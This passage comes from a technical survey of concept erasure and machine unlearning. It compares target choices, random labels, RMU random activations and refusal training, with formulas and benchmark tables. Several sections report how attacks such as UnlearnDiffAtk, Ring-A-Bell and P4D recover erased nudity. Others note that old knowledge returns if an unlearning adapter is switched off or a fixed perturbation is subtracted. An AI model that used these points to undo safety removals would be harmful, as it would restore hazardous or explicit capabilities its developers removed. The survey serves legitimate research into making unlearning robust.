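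Overlapping targets removed the least and did little damage. Unrelated targets removed more but did the most damage, both to close neighbours and to a wider set of concepts. Siblings had the highest average on a score that combines removal $S$ with damage $D$:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)(1-D)$$

Removal beyond the threshold $\tau$ does not raise the score. If $\tau$ is 0.8, a sibling with $S=0.8$ and $D=0.1$ scores 0.90, while an unrelated target with $S=0.95$ and $D=0.35$ scores 0.65. This score suits a developer who only needs the concept to disappear from ordinary pictures, but it doesn't count any protection that stronger removal gives against attacks.

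The choice of target matters more for some concepts than for others. Zhang and colleagues copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much the model's response to the concept weakened. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the effect. For objects and artists' styles, the effect was spread over more layers, and removal worked less reliably across seven types of target. This is only a correlation, but it fits Moon and colleagues' finding that generic substitutes worked much better for celebrities than for styles.

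To find a sibling, SELECT first has a language model list candidates. It then uses BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to check whether a candidate has the same associations as the removed concept. BERT completes sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ...", and SELECT averages the probabilities BERT assigns to associated words such as "red", "wound" and "stain". If this average is 0.04 for "blood" and 0.03 for a candidate, the ratio is 0.75, and using that candidate would probably bring back bloodlike pictures. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest ratios.

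Next, it puts each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts in place of the removed concept. The target is the candidate that produces the most natural sentences, meaning those with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The runners-up join the retain set, so that training also protects the removed concept's close neighbours.

The clearest gains came with SPEED, an erasure method that calculates new weights directly instead of training them step by step. The "fixed general" target was a word such as "sky" or "ground". The table shows the average recognition rates after the removal of nine objects, one at a time:

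| What the prompt names | Empty target (%) | Fixed general target (%) | SELECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed object | 45.9 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| Its synonyms or variants | 49.5 | 44.1 | 7.6 |
| Close neighbours | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Unrelated concepts | 94.6 | 94.6 | 97.0 |

With SPEED, distant targets did little damage but often failed to remove the object. After SPEED removed "cat" using an empty target, the model still drew recognisable cats 85% of the time. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, the empty prompt erased the concept thoroughly but damaged neighbouring concepts. The effect of distance evidently depends on the erasure method. SELECT changes both the target and the retain set, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sibling target.

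In other tests, stronger removal came with worse results on other measures. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with MACE, switching from the fixed target "a person" to individual targets reduced recognition of the erased people from 2.5% to 1.6%, but also reduced recognition of the other celebrities from 79.0% to 76.9%. For nudity, they replaced the target "a person wearing clothes" with specific alternatives such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". The number of exposed body parts fell from 80 to 33, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rose from 9.2 to 14.3.

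Choosing siblings independently also becomes harder as the list of removals grows, because the best substitute for one celebrity may be another whom the developer has to erase too.

### Limits instead of a fixed point

A target can also end up too close to the removed concept by accident. SUMA, another erasure method, uses textual inversion to find a nearby target. It takes artificial inputs from early in that search, which may still describe something more general than the concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* explains that this can fail because the early inputs may converge rapidly on the concept itself, leaving the model with little to unlearn.

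The paper's own method (PPAA) sets limits on how the concept may move. The user still supplies a generic anchor, such as "person" for Barack Obama. Let $p_e$ and $p_g$ be the text embeddings of the erased concept and the anchor, and let $W_0$ and $W$ be the cross-attention weights before and after editing. A *push* loss penalises the edited concept for staying too similar to its old self:

$$L_{\text{push}}=\max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e,W_0p_e)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big)$$

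A *pull* loss penalises it for losing too much of its original similarity to the anchor:

$$L_{\text{pull}}=\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e,W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e,W_0p_g)},\,0\right)$$

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The division matters because concepts start at different distances from their anchors. In the paper's example, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", while "street performer" has a similarity of only 0.4. Requiring each to keep 80% of its similarity gives minimums of 0.72 and 0.32. Among 50 real celebrities, the starting similarity to a generic anchor ranged from 0.13 to 0.88.

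Both losses are zero anywhere within the limits, so they define a range of acceptable outputs. The developer can move the pictures further from the old concept by lowering $m_{\text{push}}$. The experiments used 0.40 for $m_{\text{pull}}$.

The method gave a better balance than earlier ones for celebrities, styles and characters. For celebrities and styles, the tests covered other concepts of the same kind, such as Will Smith after the removal of Barack Obama. Its resistance to attacks on nudity removal was uneven. CCE attacks with textual inversion, while UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt that brings the concept back. CMMD measures how far ordinary pictures have moved from the original model's, and lower is better:

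| Method | CCE success (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69 | 92 | 13.9 |
| UCE | 79 | 92 | 4.1 |
| DUO | 1 | 47 | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 4 | 8 | 139.5 |
| PPAA | 20 | 83 | 1.4 |

PPAA did the least damage to ordinary pictures, but UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered nudity in most cases. STEREO, which trains against recovery attacks, resisted the attack far better but changed ordinary pictures about 100 times as much as PPAA did on this scale.

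### The case for a distant target

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that a nearby target is one cause of such leakage. They treat a concept as a cluster of related words and use the network's noise predictions to measure the distances between them. "Nudity" and "naked" were close together, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD considerably changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had little effect on those for the other three words. The researchers suspect that attack prompts work because they fall near the centre of the cluster. If the target is also near that centre, training may never remove what the whole cluster has in common.

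They support this with a lower bound on how far erasure moves the prediction. Let $\sqrt{\Delta}$ be the original distance between the predictions for the erased prompt and the target, and let $\sqrt{\delta}$ be the distance that remains after training. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_0(c_e)\rVert\;\ge\;\sqrt{\Delta}-\sqrt{\delta}$$

Suppose the original prediction is 0.5 and training gets within 0.02 of the target. Using a sibling concept at 0.42 as the target guarantees a shift of at least 0.06, while a more distant target at −0.1 guarantees at least 0.58. Similarly, Heng and Soh's corollary for Selective Amnesia shows that a less similar surrogate lowers the likelihood of the old pictures further. However, the minimum shift is guaranteed only for the erased prompt, so experiments are needed to determine whether predictions for synonyms and attack prompts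 also shift.

AEGIS learns an artificial input close to the centre of the cluster and puts it into ESD's formula in place of the concept's name. The target therefore lies on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction from the centre of the concept. The most direct evidence is a test in which Li and colleagues gave ESD this target in place of its usual one. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 76% to 26%, and the rate for the same prompts, unaltered, fell from 20% to 6%.

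They also compared the full method with AGE and others on nudity removal. P4D is another attack that searches for prompts:

| Method | P4D success (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | Ring-A-Bell success (%) | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 89.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 16.8 |
| ESD | 87.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 18.2 |
| AEGIS | 12.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.4 |

AGE left nudity in only 1.5% of pictures in Bui and colleagues' own test, so good results on ordinary prompts were a poor guide to how it would withstand an attack. AEGIS also trains on attack prompts, so the target is not the only reason for the difference. AEGIS protects other concepts by limiting changes to the weights, without a retain set.

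AEGIS's image quality was only slightly worse than AGE's, but this is weak evidence that a distant target does little damage. The Fréchet Inception Distance in this comparison measures image quality across pictures in general, while Bui and colleagues found the strongest damage close to the erased concept. A method could therefore badly damage concepts near the erased one and still get a good score.

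### Leakage and damage across methods

The right distance therefore depends partly on which risk matters most to the developer. Someone removing one cartoon character from a hosted service may care most about keeping the others, which favours a sibling. A developer who removes nudity from a model and releases it for download has to expect attacks, and a more distant target is more useful against those.

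Moon and colleagues ran their test of closely related things, which they call *pinpoint-ness*, on all four categories of removed concept. CLIP picked the 100 words for each concept, and every model drew ten pictures per word. These are the averages across the categories:

| Method | Removed concept, ordinary prompts (%) | Removed concept, Ring-A-Bell (%) | Related concepts still drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
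| Original model | 64.9 | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| Concept ablation | 30.1 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 25.2 | 53.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8 | 19.6 | 50.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 12.5 | 30.6 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 14.8 | 26.0 |
| RECELER | 8.6 | 10.7 | 31.6 |

The three methods that best preserved related concepts also left the most of the removed concept intact. This may reflect the trade-off between near and distant targets, but the methods also differ in which weights they change, how long they train and how they protect other concepts. For example, RECELER uses the same kind of target as ESD, but it trains a small added module and uses a mask to confine the change to the removed concept. It did better than ESD in all three columns.

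The results for UCE also suggest that how well a model preserves other concepts does not depend only on the target. In these runs UCE used the empty prompt, yet it preserved related concepts as well as concept ablation did with hand-picked anchors. But when Bui and colleagues erased several objects together, UCE preserved the least of all the methods they compared. The number of concepts a developer removes at once may therefore matter as much as the distance to the target.

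The benchmark also shows that "close" can mean similar in appearance as well as in category. The models were worse at drawing bananas after Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, was removed. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures, UCE in six, concept ablation in four, ESD in two and RECELER in one. MACE drew some in the wrong colour. Ten pictures is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the edits also weakened features, such as colour, that bananas share with Pikachu. A retain set built from Pikachu's siblings, the other cartoon characters, would not include bananas and so would not protect them.

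## Random labels, noise and random activations

Choosing a substitute takes work, and a poor choice can leave traces of the removed concept or damage related ones. A developer can use a random substitute instead. Heng and Soh trained an image model to draw noise in place of aeroplanes. In classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, developers replace the correct label with a random one. In language models, they can randomise the answer or the activations, which are the numbers that a middle layer of the network passes to the next layer.

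### What a random label converges to

Suppose a classifier has $K$ classes and must forget a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$. *Random relabelling* draws a wrong label $y'$ and trains on it with the ordinary loss, $-\log p(y'\mid x)$. The result depends on how often the developer draws a new label.

With a single draw, the loss is lowest when the model gives $y'$ a probability of one, so the model swaps one memorised answer for another. If the developer redraws the label on every pass through the data, the average loss is

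$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}\log p(y'\mid x)$$

This is lowest when every wrong label has a probability of $1/(K-1)$ and the correct one has zero. A developer can also train on a uniform distribution, which gives every label $1/K$, including the correct one. In the toy example with four replies, the endpoints are:

| Target | True answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
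| Wrong reply drawn once (here A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong reply redrawn each pass | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never-trained reference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The uniform target leaves the true answer two and a half times as likely as in the reference. Its truth ratio is 1, compared with 3.5 for the reference. Redrawing wrong replies makes the true answer too unlikely, because a model that had never seen the fact would still sometimes guess it.

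Training usually stops well before it reaches these endpoints. A network that sees many similar pictures with different random labels also tends to learn the average of those labels before it memorises each one, so labels drawn once can act like a uniform target for a while.

### SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, combined random relabelling with a restriction on which weights may change. They compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set once, at the original weights. Weights whose gradient is at least as large as the median may change, and the other half stay frozen. Training then minimises

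$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Their pseudocode draws each wrong label once, before training. In the main test, a classifier had to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The last column comes from a *membership inference attack*, which guesses from a model's output whether an image was in the training data:

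| Model | Errors on forgotten images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forgotten images the attack judged unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.2 | 94.3 | 12.9 |
| Random labels, all weights | 7.6 | 92.8 | 37.4 |
| SalUn | 2.9 | 93.9 | 14.4 |

The attack classified 37% of the forgotten images as unseen after plain relabelling, but only 13% for the retrained model, which had never seen them, so relabelling overshot. The retrained model also classified about 95% of these images correctly, so a wrong label is the wrong target for nearly all of them. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found the same mismatch in gradient ascent. SalUn ends near the retrained model because the frozen weights, the retain loss and the short training keep it from reaching its target. When half the data was removed, SalUn's accuracy on the retained images fell to 94%, compared with 100% for retraining.

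The diffusion version trains the network to make the same prediction for the removed class name $c$ as for a different one, $c'$:

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\right\rVert^2$$

A retain loss protects the other classes. When Fan and colleagues removed "airplane" from a small diffusion model, relabelling without restricting which weights could change spoiled other classes. Choosing the trainable weights at random also harmed other classes and sometimes turned the removed class into noise. Training 90% of the weights lowered image quality, while a model with only 10% trainable still generated aeroplanes.

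On Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues removed ten object classes one at a time. A classifier failed to find the removed object in 99.8% of SalUn's pictures and 99.4% of ESD's, and SalUn had a slightly better average Fréchet Inception Distance, 1.22 compared with 1.49. SalUn's pictures also showed the fewest exposed body parts among the methods they tested on removing nudity. That result is little evidence about random targets, because they mapped "a photo of a nude person" to "a photo of a person wearing clothes", which is an ordinary anchor.

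### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* takes some weight from the correct label and spreads it over all of them:

$$y^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $y$ is a list with a one for the correct label and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. In Pang and colleagues' three-class example, a rate of 0.3 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and a rate of −0.3 turns it into (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines negative rates with gradient ascent, which reverses all the signs. At a rate of −0.3, training then pushes the correct label down with a weight of 1.2 and each wrong one up with a weight of 0.1.

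They point out that gradient ascent starts slowly on a well-memorised example because its gradient is almost zero. Smoothing makes the initial changes larger, as the softmax formula shows. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.99 and the two wrong ones share the rest equally. With a step of size 1, gradient ascent lowers the correct logit by 0.01 and raises each wrong one by 0.005. With smoothing at −0.3, it lowers the correct logit by 0.21 and raises each wrong one by 0.105.

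Di and colleagues also expect the extra term to leave the model with equally low confidence in every wrong label. In this simple calculation it doesn't, because it adds the same amount to every wrong logit. If one wrong label starts with a higher logit than the others, the gap still grows, as it does under gradient ascent.

They tested two versions on removing a whole class. UGradSL trains until it has gone through the forget set, while the slower UGradSL+ goes through the retain set:

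| Method | CIFAR-10: errors on the class (%) | CIFAR-10: test accuracy (%) | ImageNet: errors on the class (%) | ImageNet: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 94.5 | 100 | 69.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.2 | 73.1 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Random labels | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 62.9 |
| UGradSL | 95.0 | 86.8 | 100 | 65.9 |
| UGradSL+ | 100 | 94.3 | 100 | 66.8 |

Random labels suit this task because a classifier retrained without a class misclassifies every picture of it. They did no harm on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they lowered test accuracy by almost seven points, about twice as much as smoothing did.

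Random labels are less suitable when the forgotten examples belong to a class that the model keeps. Di and colleagues removed one kind of picture from a broader category, such as one fish among several. The retrained model misclassified 13% of the forgotten pictures, and the randomly relabelled model misclassified 57%. For randomly selected newsgroup posts, the figures were 7% and 37%. For randomly selected CIFAR-100 images, random labels produced fewer errors than retraining, at 4% compared with 29%. UGradSL misclassified 80% of the forgotten pictures from the broader category, and tuning it to match retraining reduced this to 23%.

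### Poor conditioning and meaningful labels

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that random labels and gradient ascent can be "poorly conditioned", meaning that their updates can be large or misdirected and so move class boundaries well beyond the forgotten examples. Their hardest test used Swin-T, an image transformer with 28 million parameters, on 200 classes of small photographs. When 10% of the data was forgotten, test accuracy was 49.9% with SalUn, compared with 59.3% with retraining.

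That gap is weak evidence against random labels. Continuing to train on the retained images alone gave 51.0%, so most of the loss seems to come from the extra training. On the combined measure, SalUn was also the closest of all the methods to retraining when the forget set was only 1% of the data.

The problem was clearer with Bad Teacher, an earlier method that trains the model to copy an incompetent network's predictions on the forget set. The model kept almost all of its test accuracy in the 1% test, but a membership inference attack scored 25%, where chance is 50%. An attacker could reverse the attack's ranking and score 75%, so unusually low confidence can reveal the forgotten examples as clearly as high confidence does.

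*MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces random labels with related ones. A model that handles both text and images estimates how similar each class is to every other. MeGU combines these estimates with the classifier's predictions for each picture to rank every class except the correct one. It then takes the label about 30% of the way down the list, or roughly the thirtieth closest of 100 classes. The researchers expect that a label too close to the correct one would leave the old features in place and that one too distant would damage the model, much as with substitutes for image generators. MeGU also adds learned noise to each picture to be forgotten, which weakens features of the old class and strengthens those of the new one.

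When Wang and colleagues used MeGU to remove "rocket" from a CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy on rockets fell from 83% to zero. It fell only to 57% when they replaced the related labels with random ones, and to 3% when they kept the related labels but left out the noise. Amnesiac, an earlier method that uses random labels, also reached zero on rockets, though its accuracy on other classes was about two points lower than MeGU's. The 57% result is therefore probably due to combining random labels with noise designed for related labels.

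The test on 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images is better evidence for meaningful labels. The retrained model, which had never seen these images, classified 94% of them correctly, compared with 86% for MeGU and 55% for Amnesiac. MeGU was much closer to the retrained model, though it still made more mistakes.

### Random answers in language models

A multiple-choice question has a short list of answers, so a developer can relabel it as they would a picture. Open questions have no such list, so in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow the replacement to be either "random task labels" or a refusal such as "I don't know". Both use ordinary cross-entropy loss on the new answer.

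For an open question, both obvious kinds of random target are worse than a refusal, which is coherent and doesn't teach the model to state something false. Sampling tokens uniformly produces a string of unrelated word fragments. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, any particular five-token phrase has a probability of about $3\times10^{-23}$. Using a complete answer from elsewhere in the data keeps the reply fluent, but it teaches the model to state something false, such as another person's details.

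Training a model to choose random options also changes it less than its test score implies. Suppose training makes the letters A to D equally likely for a multiple-choice question about a pathogen. Accuracy on that test falls to 25%, the same as random guessing, but the training only covered choosing letters. The model may still describe the pathogen when a user asks in ordinary words.

Gao and colleagues limit damage by leaving the original weights unchanged. They train a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) and a separate detector that estimates how closely each input resembles the forgotten data. The adapter acts more strongly on inputs that match more closely. For each new unlearning request, an extra loss steers the adapter's changes away from directions that earlier requests used. The method needs no retain set, but the old answers remain in the frozen weights, so anyone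 who can switch off the adapter can recover them.

### Random activations

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) avoids the question of which words to produce. It acts on the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The developer draws a vector $u$ with entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length one and keeps it fixed. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

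$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's activation in the edited model, $h_0(x)$ is the same layer's activation in the original, and $c$ sets the length of the target. Training aims to make the activation equal $c\,u$ for text on the removed topic and stay at $h_0(x)$ for all other text. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss applies at one layer, but its gradient also reaches the earlier layers that the developer allows to change.

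Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, used an early version of their method, called CUT, to compare the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. Training then shifted activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. They expected this to be more precise than using a generic direction, but their later method, RMU, used a random vector.

#### Why the model loses confidence

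Dang and colleagues analyse what happens if training succeeds. They assume that the activation for every token of forgotten text becomes $z+e$, where $z=c\,u$ and $e$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$. Let $g$ stand for the remaining layers, $J$ for the derivatives of $g$ at $z$, and $W$ for the matrix that turns the last layer's output into logits. For small errors,

$$\text{logits}\approx W\,g(z)+W J e$$

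The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean $W g(z)$ and covariance $\eta\,W J J^{\top} W^{\top}$. The mean depends on the random vector and the later layers but no longer on the question, so only the error $e$ contains information that distinguishes one forgotten question from another. The logits therefore do little to favor the right token, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the model will reply with low confidence and produce wrong or nonsensical text.

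The algebra explains the wrong answers better than it explains the low confidence. The mean is a fixed list of logits, and the derivation allows it to strongly favour one token. Dang and colleagues argue that a larger $c$ adds randomness, because the variance of $c\,u$ grows with $c^2$. But the developer draws $u$ only once, so that variance describes how models trained with different vectors would differ, rather than how much one model's replies vary.

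They also suggest why RMU models are hard to jailbreak. Many automated attacks adjust a prompt by following the gradient from the desired answer back to the input. If the activations hardly depend on the prompt, the gradient is little help in choosing what to change.

#### Choosing the layer and the length

The original activations have different lengths at different layers, so a fixed $c$ doesn't suit them all. Suppose their length is 10 at an early layer and 100 at a later one. With $c=20$, training has to double the length of the early activations and cut that of the later ones to a fifth. Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers.

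Depth also matters because the same disturbance scrambles the output more if it enters early. When Dang and colleagues added the same noise at an early layer of Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, its effect weakened in deeper layers. Their *Adaptive RMU* sets the length of each target to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. With a multiple of 5, the targets in the example would have lengths of 50 and 500. The researchers report that this makes unlearning work at most layers without extra computation.

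#### Results on hazardous knowledge

In the comparison from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, RMU removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B nearly as well as plain suppression but kept far more general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 55%. CUT, with its chosen direction, had similar results in Li and colleagues' own tests:

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP computer security (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
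| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The two studies used different set-ups, so the two-point difference in MMLU doesn't show that the novice direction is better. Both methods trained on text about the topics, such as research papers, not on the test questions, so the near-chance scores are evidence that the models forgot more than the training examples. Random answers to questions used in training wouldn't be evidence of this.

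To check whether CUT had only hidden the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the right answer from the model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance at every layer, but a more complex classifier or brief retraining might still recover the knowledge.

The average MMLU score does not show how much accuracy falls in subjects close to the removed topics. CUT preserved accuracy in college biology and college computer science but sharply reduced it in virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such problems to "unstructured, feature-agnostic perturbations", which also disturb harmless knowledge that shares features with the forgotten material, and proposes selective perturbations instead.

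When asked about a removed topic, an RMU model gives an invented or garbled reply with no explanation, because it was not trained to say that it doesn't know. Some later methods add a refusal for this reason.

### When a random target becomes a new answer

A random target that is drawn once and then kept fixed is as definite to the model as the answer it replaced. With fixed random labels, the model can learn a particular false answer for each example. RMU trains the model to produce the same random activation vector for a whole topic, so the model has to keep recognising the topic to produce it.

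The direction of the fixed vector also affects the model's behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B then scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while still unlearning the hazardous material. If a chosen direction can add an unrelated behaviour, a random one might do so too without anyone noticing.

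RMU's random directions also resemble one another, because every entry of $u$ is positive. In a network with thousands of activations per layer, two separate draws have a cosine similarity close to $\tfrac14\big/\tfrac13=0.75$, whereas two drawn evenly from all possible directions would have a similarity near zero.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tests a variant that adds a random vector to the original activation instead of replacing it:

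$$h_{\text{target}}(x)=h_0(x)+c\,\varepsilon$$

Different questions then have different targets, so the topic no longer has one standard response. But each target also contains all the information in the original activation. If $\varepsilon$ were the same for every input, anyone who worked it out could subtract it and recover the old knowledge. RMU's single vector contains none of that information, which makes the old answer harder to recover but gives every forgotten question the same recognizable internal pattern.

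## Training the model to refuse

A model trained towards random targets gives a wrong or garbled reply, and the user can't tell why. A developer can instead train it to say that it doesn't know or won't answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that an unlearned model should either avoid the subject or openly show ignorance. They asked a model that had not been trained on the forgotten TOFU authors about them, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations, plausible but false statements. Readers may believe and repeat such statements, and the person concerned may have to reveal the true facts to correct them.

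### Refusals as training answers

The simplest method is the refusal training that Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU. For each forgotten question $x$, it draws a refusal $r$ at random from 100 variants of "I do not know the answer", which probably keeps the model from learning one fixed sentence. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

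The first term trains the model to refuse, and the second is ordinary training on the retained questions and their answers $y$. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, this one can't fall below zero, and it specifies a complete reply.

The loss never mentions the old answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the starting point for NPO, does, with the refusal $r$ as the preferred reply and the old answer $y$ as the rejected one:

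$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the original model. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely or the old answer becomes less likely. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and used the simpler loss, but several later studies use DPO.

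### What a low loss leaves open

Suppose that refusal training raises "I don't know" to 0.97 in the toy example. The remaining 0.03 could be spread evenly over the other replies or keep its original proportions:

| Reply | Even remainder | Original proportions | Never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
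| "I don't know" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| True answer in a forced choice | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.125 |

Both models refuse 97% of the time, so the simple refusal loss is $-\log 0.97$, or about 0.03, for each. The DPO loss with $\beta=1$ also barely differs between them, starting at 0.69 and ending below 0.002 for both. Yet in a forced choice, the first model's accuracy is at chance, while the second's matches the original model's.

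If each logit could move freely, as in the earlier calculation for gradient ascent, training with the simple loss would end between these two cases. When the probability of "I don't know" reached 0.97, the true answer would have a probability of about 0.014, which becomes 0.48 in a forced choice, and would still be the most likely of the remaining replies.

### Keeping refusals away from retained questions

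Refusals also spread to questions the model should still answer. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions from 5% of TOFU, its ROUGE scores on the retained questions fell at nearly the same rate as its scores on the forgotten ones, because it had started refusing most questions of both kinds. Both sets ask about invented authors, so their questions look much alike.

They also found that refusal training hardly changed the measured probability of the original answers. This can happen because their measure averages the probability of each token given all the correct tokens before it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and training cuts only the first to 0.01. The average falls from 0.90 to 0.86, although the model will almost never begin that answer.

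Ordinary retain losses try to keep the right answer likely, but they contain no term for the refusal. Yuan and colleagues therefore added an *answer preservation* loss, which compares the two replies on each retained question:

$$L_{\text{AP}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The combination with refusal training on the forget set is *IDK+AP*. The new term pushes the refusal down and the right answer up, with a strength of

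$$W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer with probability 0.85 and a refusal with probability 0.05 give $W=0.06$, so the term has little effect while the model answers as it should. $W$ rises to 0.5 if the two replies become equally likely, and to 0.94 if their probabilities swap.

In the most realistic test, Llama 3 8B had to forget 20 real people. The researchers measured usefulness on 20 other people who did not appear in training, and they also ran general tests such as TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The first two columns run from 0 to 1, and higher is better throughout:

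| Method | Usefulness on other people | Forgetting | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| Simple refusal training | 0.00 | 0.82 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 62.2 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6 | 62.0 |

The zeros exaggerate the damage a little, because the usefulness score is a harmonic mean and one component near zero pulls the whole score close to zero. IDK+AP restored most of the lost usefulness without weakening forgetting. The TriviaQA score still fell by a third, perhaps because those questions have the same short format as the forgotten ones. MMLU scores hardly changed throughout.

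The added term also needs enough retained questions to be effective. When Yuan and colleagues removed TOFU authors in nine rounds of 10% each, usefulness under IDK+AP fell to almost zero by the last round. The model still answered questions about the few remaining authors but lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set prevented most of the decline.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result on TOFU in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*. After forgetting 5% of the data, models trained by simple refusal or DPO scored 0 out of 100 for usefulness, while IDK+AP scored 75.2, compared with 75.9 before unlearning. But IDK+AP scored only 61 for forgetting. Their own method, which trains the model to copy a version of itself with less focused attention, scored 78 for forgetting with almost the same usefulness. They also point out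 that refusal training only suits question-and-answer data, since a novel or a news archive contains no questions to refuse.

### The same fact in another form

A refusal trained on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, give the example of a model that no longer answers "When was Stephen King born?" but can still fill in the missing year in a sentence about his birth. They trained models to forget well-known people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Simple refusal training reduced that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions.

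Gradient ascent, trained on plain text about the same people, reached 49% on the sentences and 20% on multiple choice. Both methods were therefore weaker when the answer was a letter that training had not targeted, but refusal lost nearly all its effect. This matches the toy model with original proportions, in which refusal hides the old answer without changing its lead over the alternatives.

### Models that reason before answering

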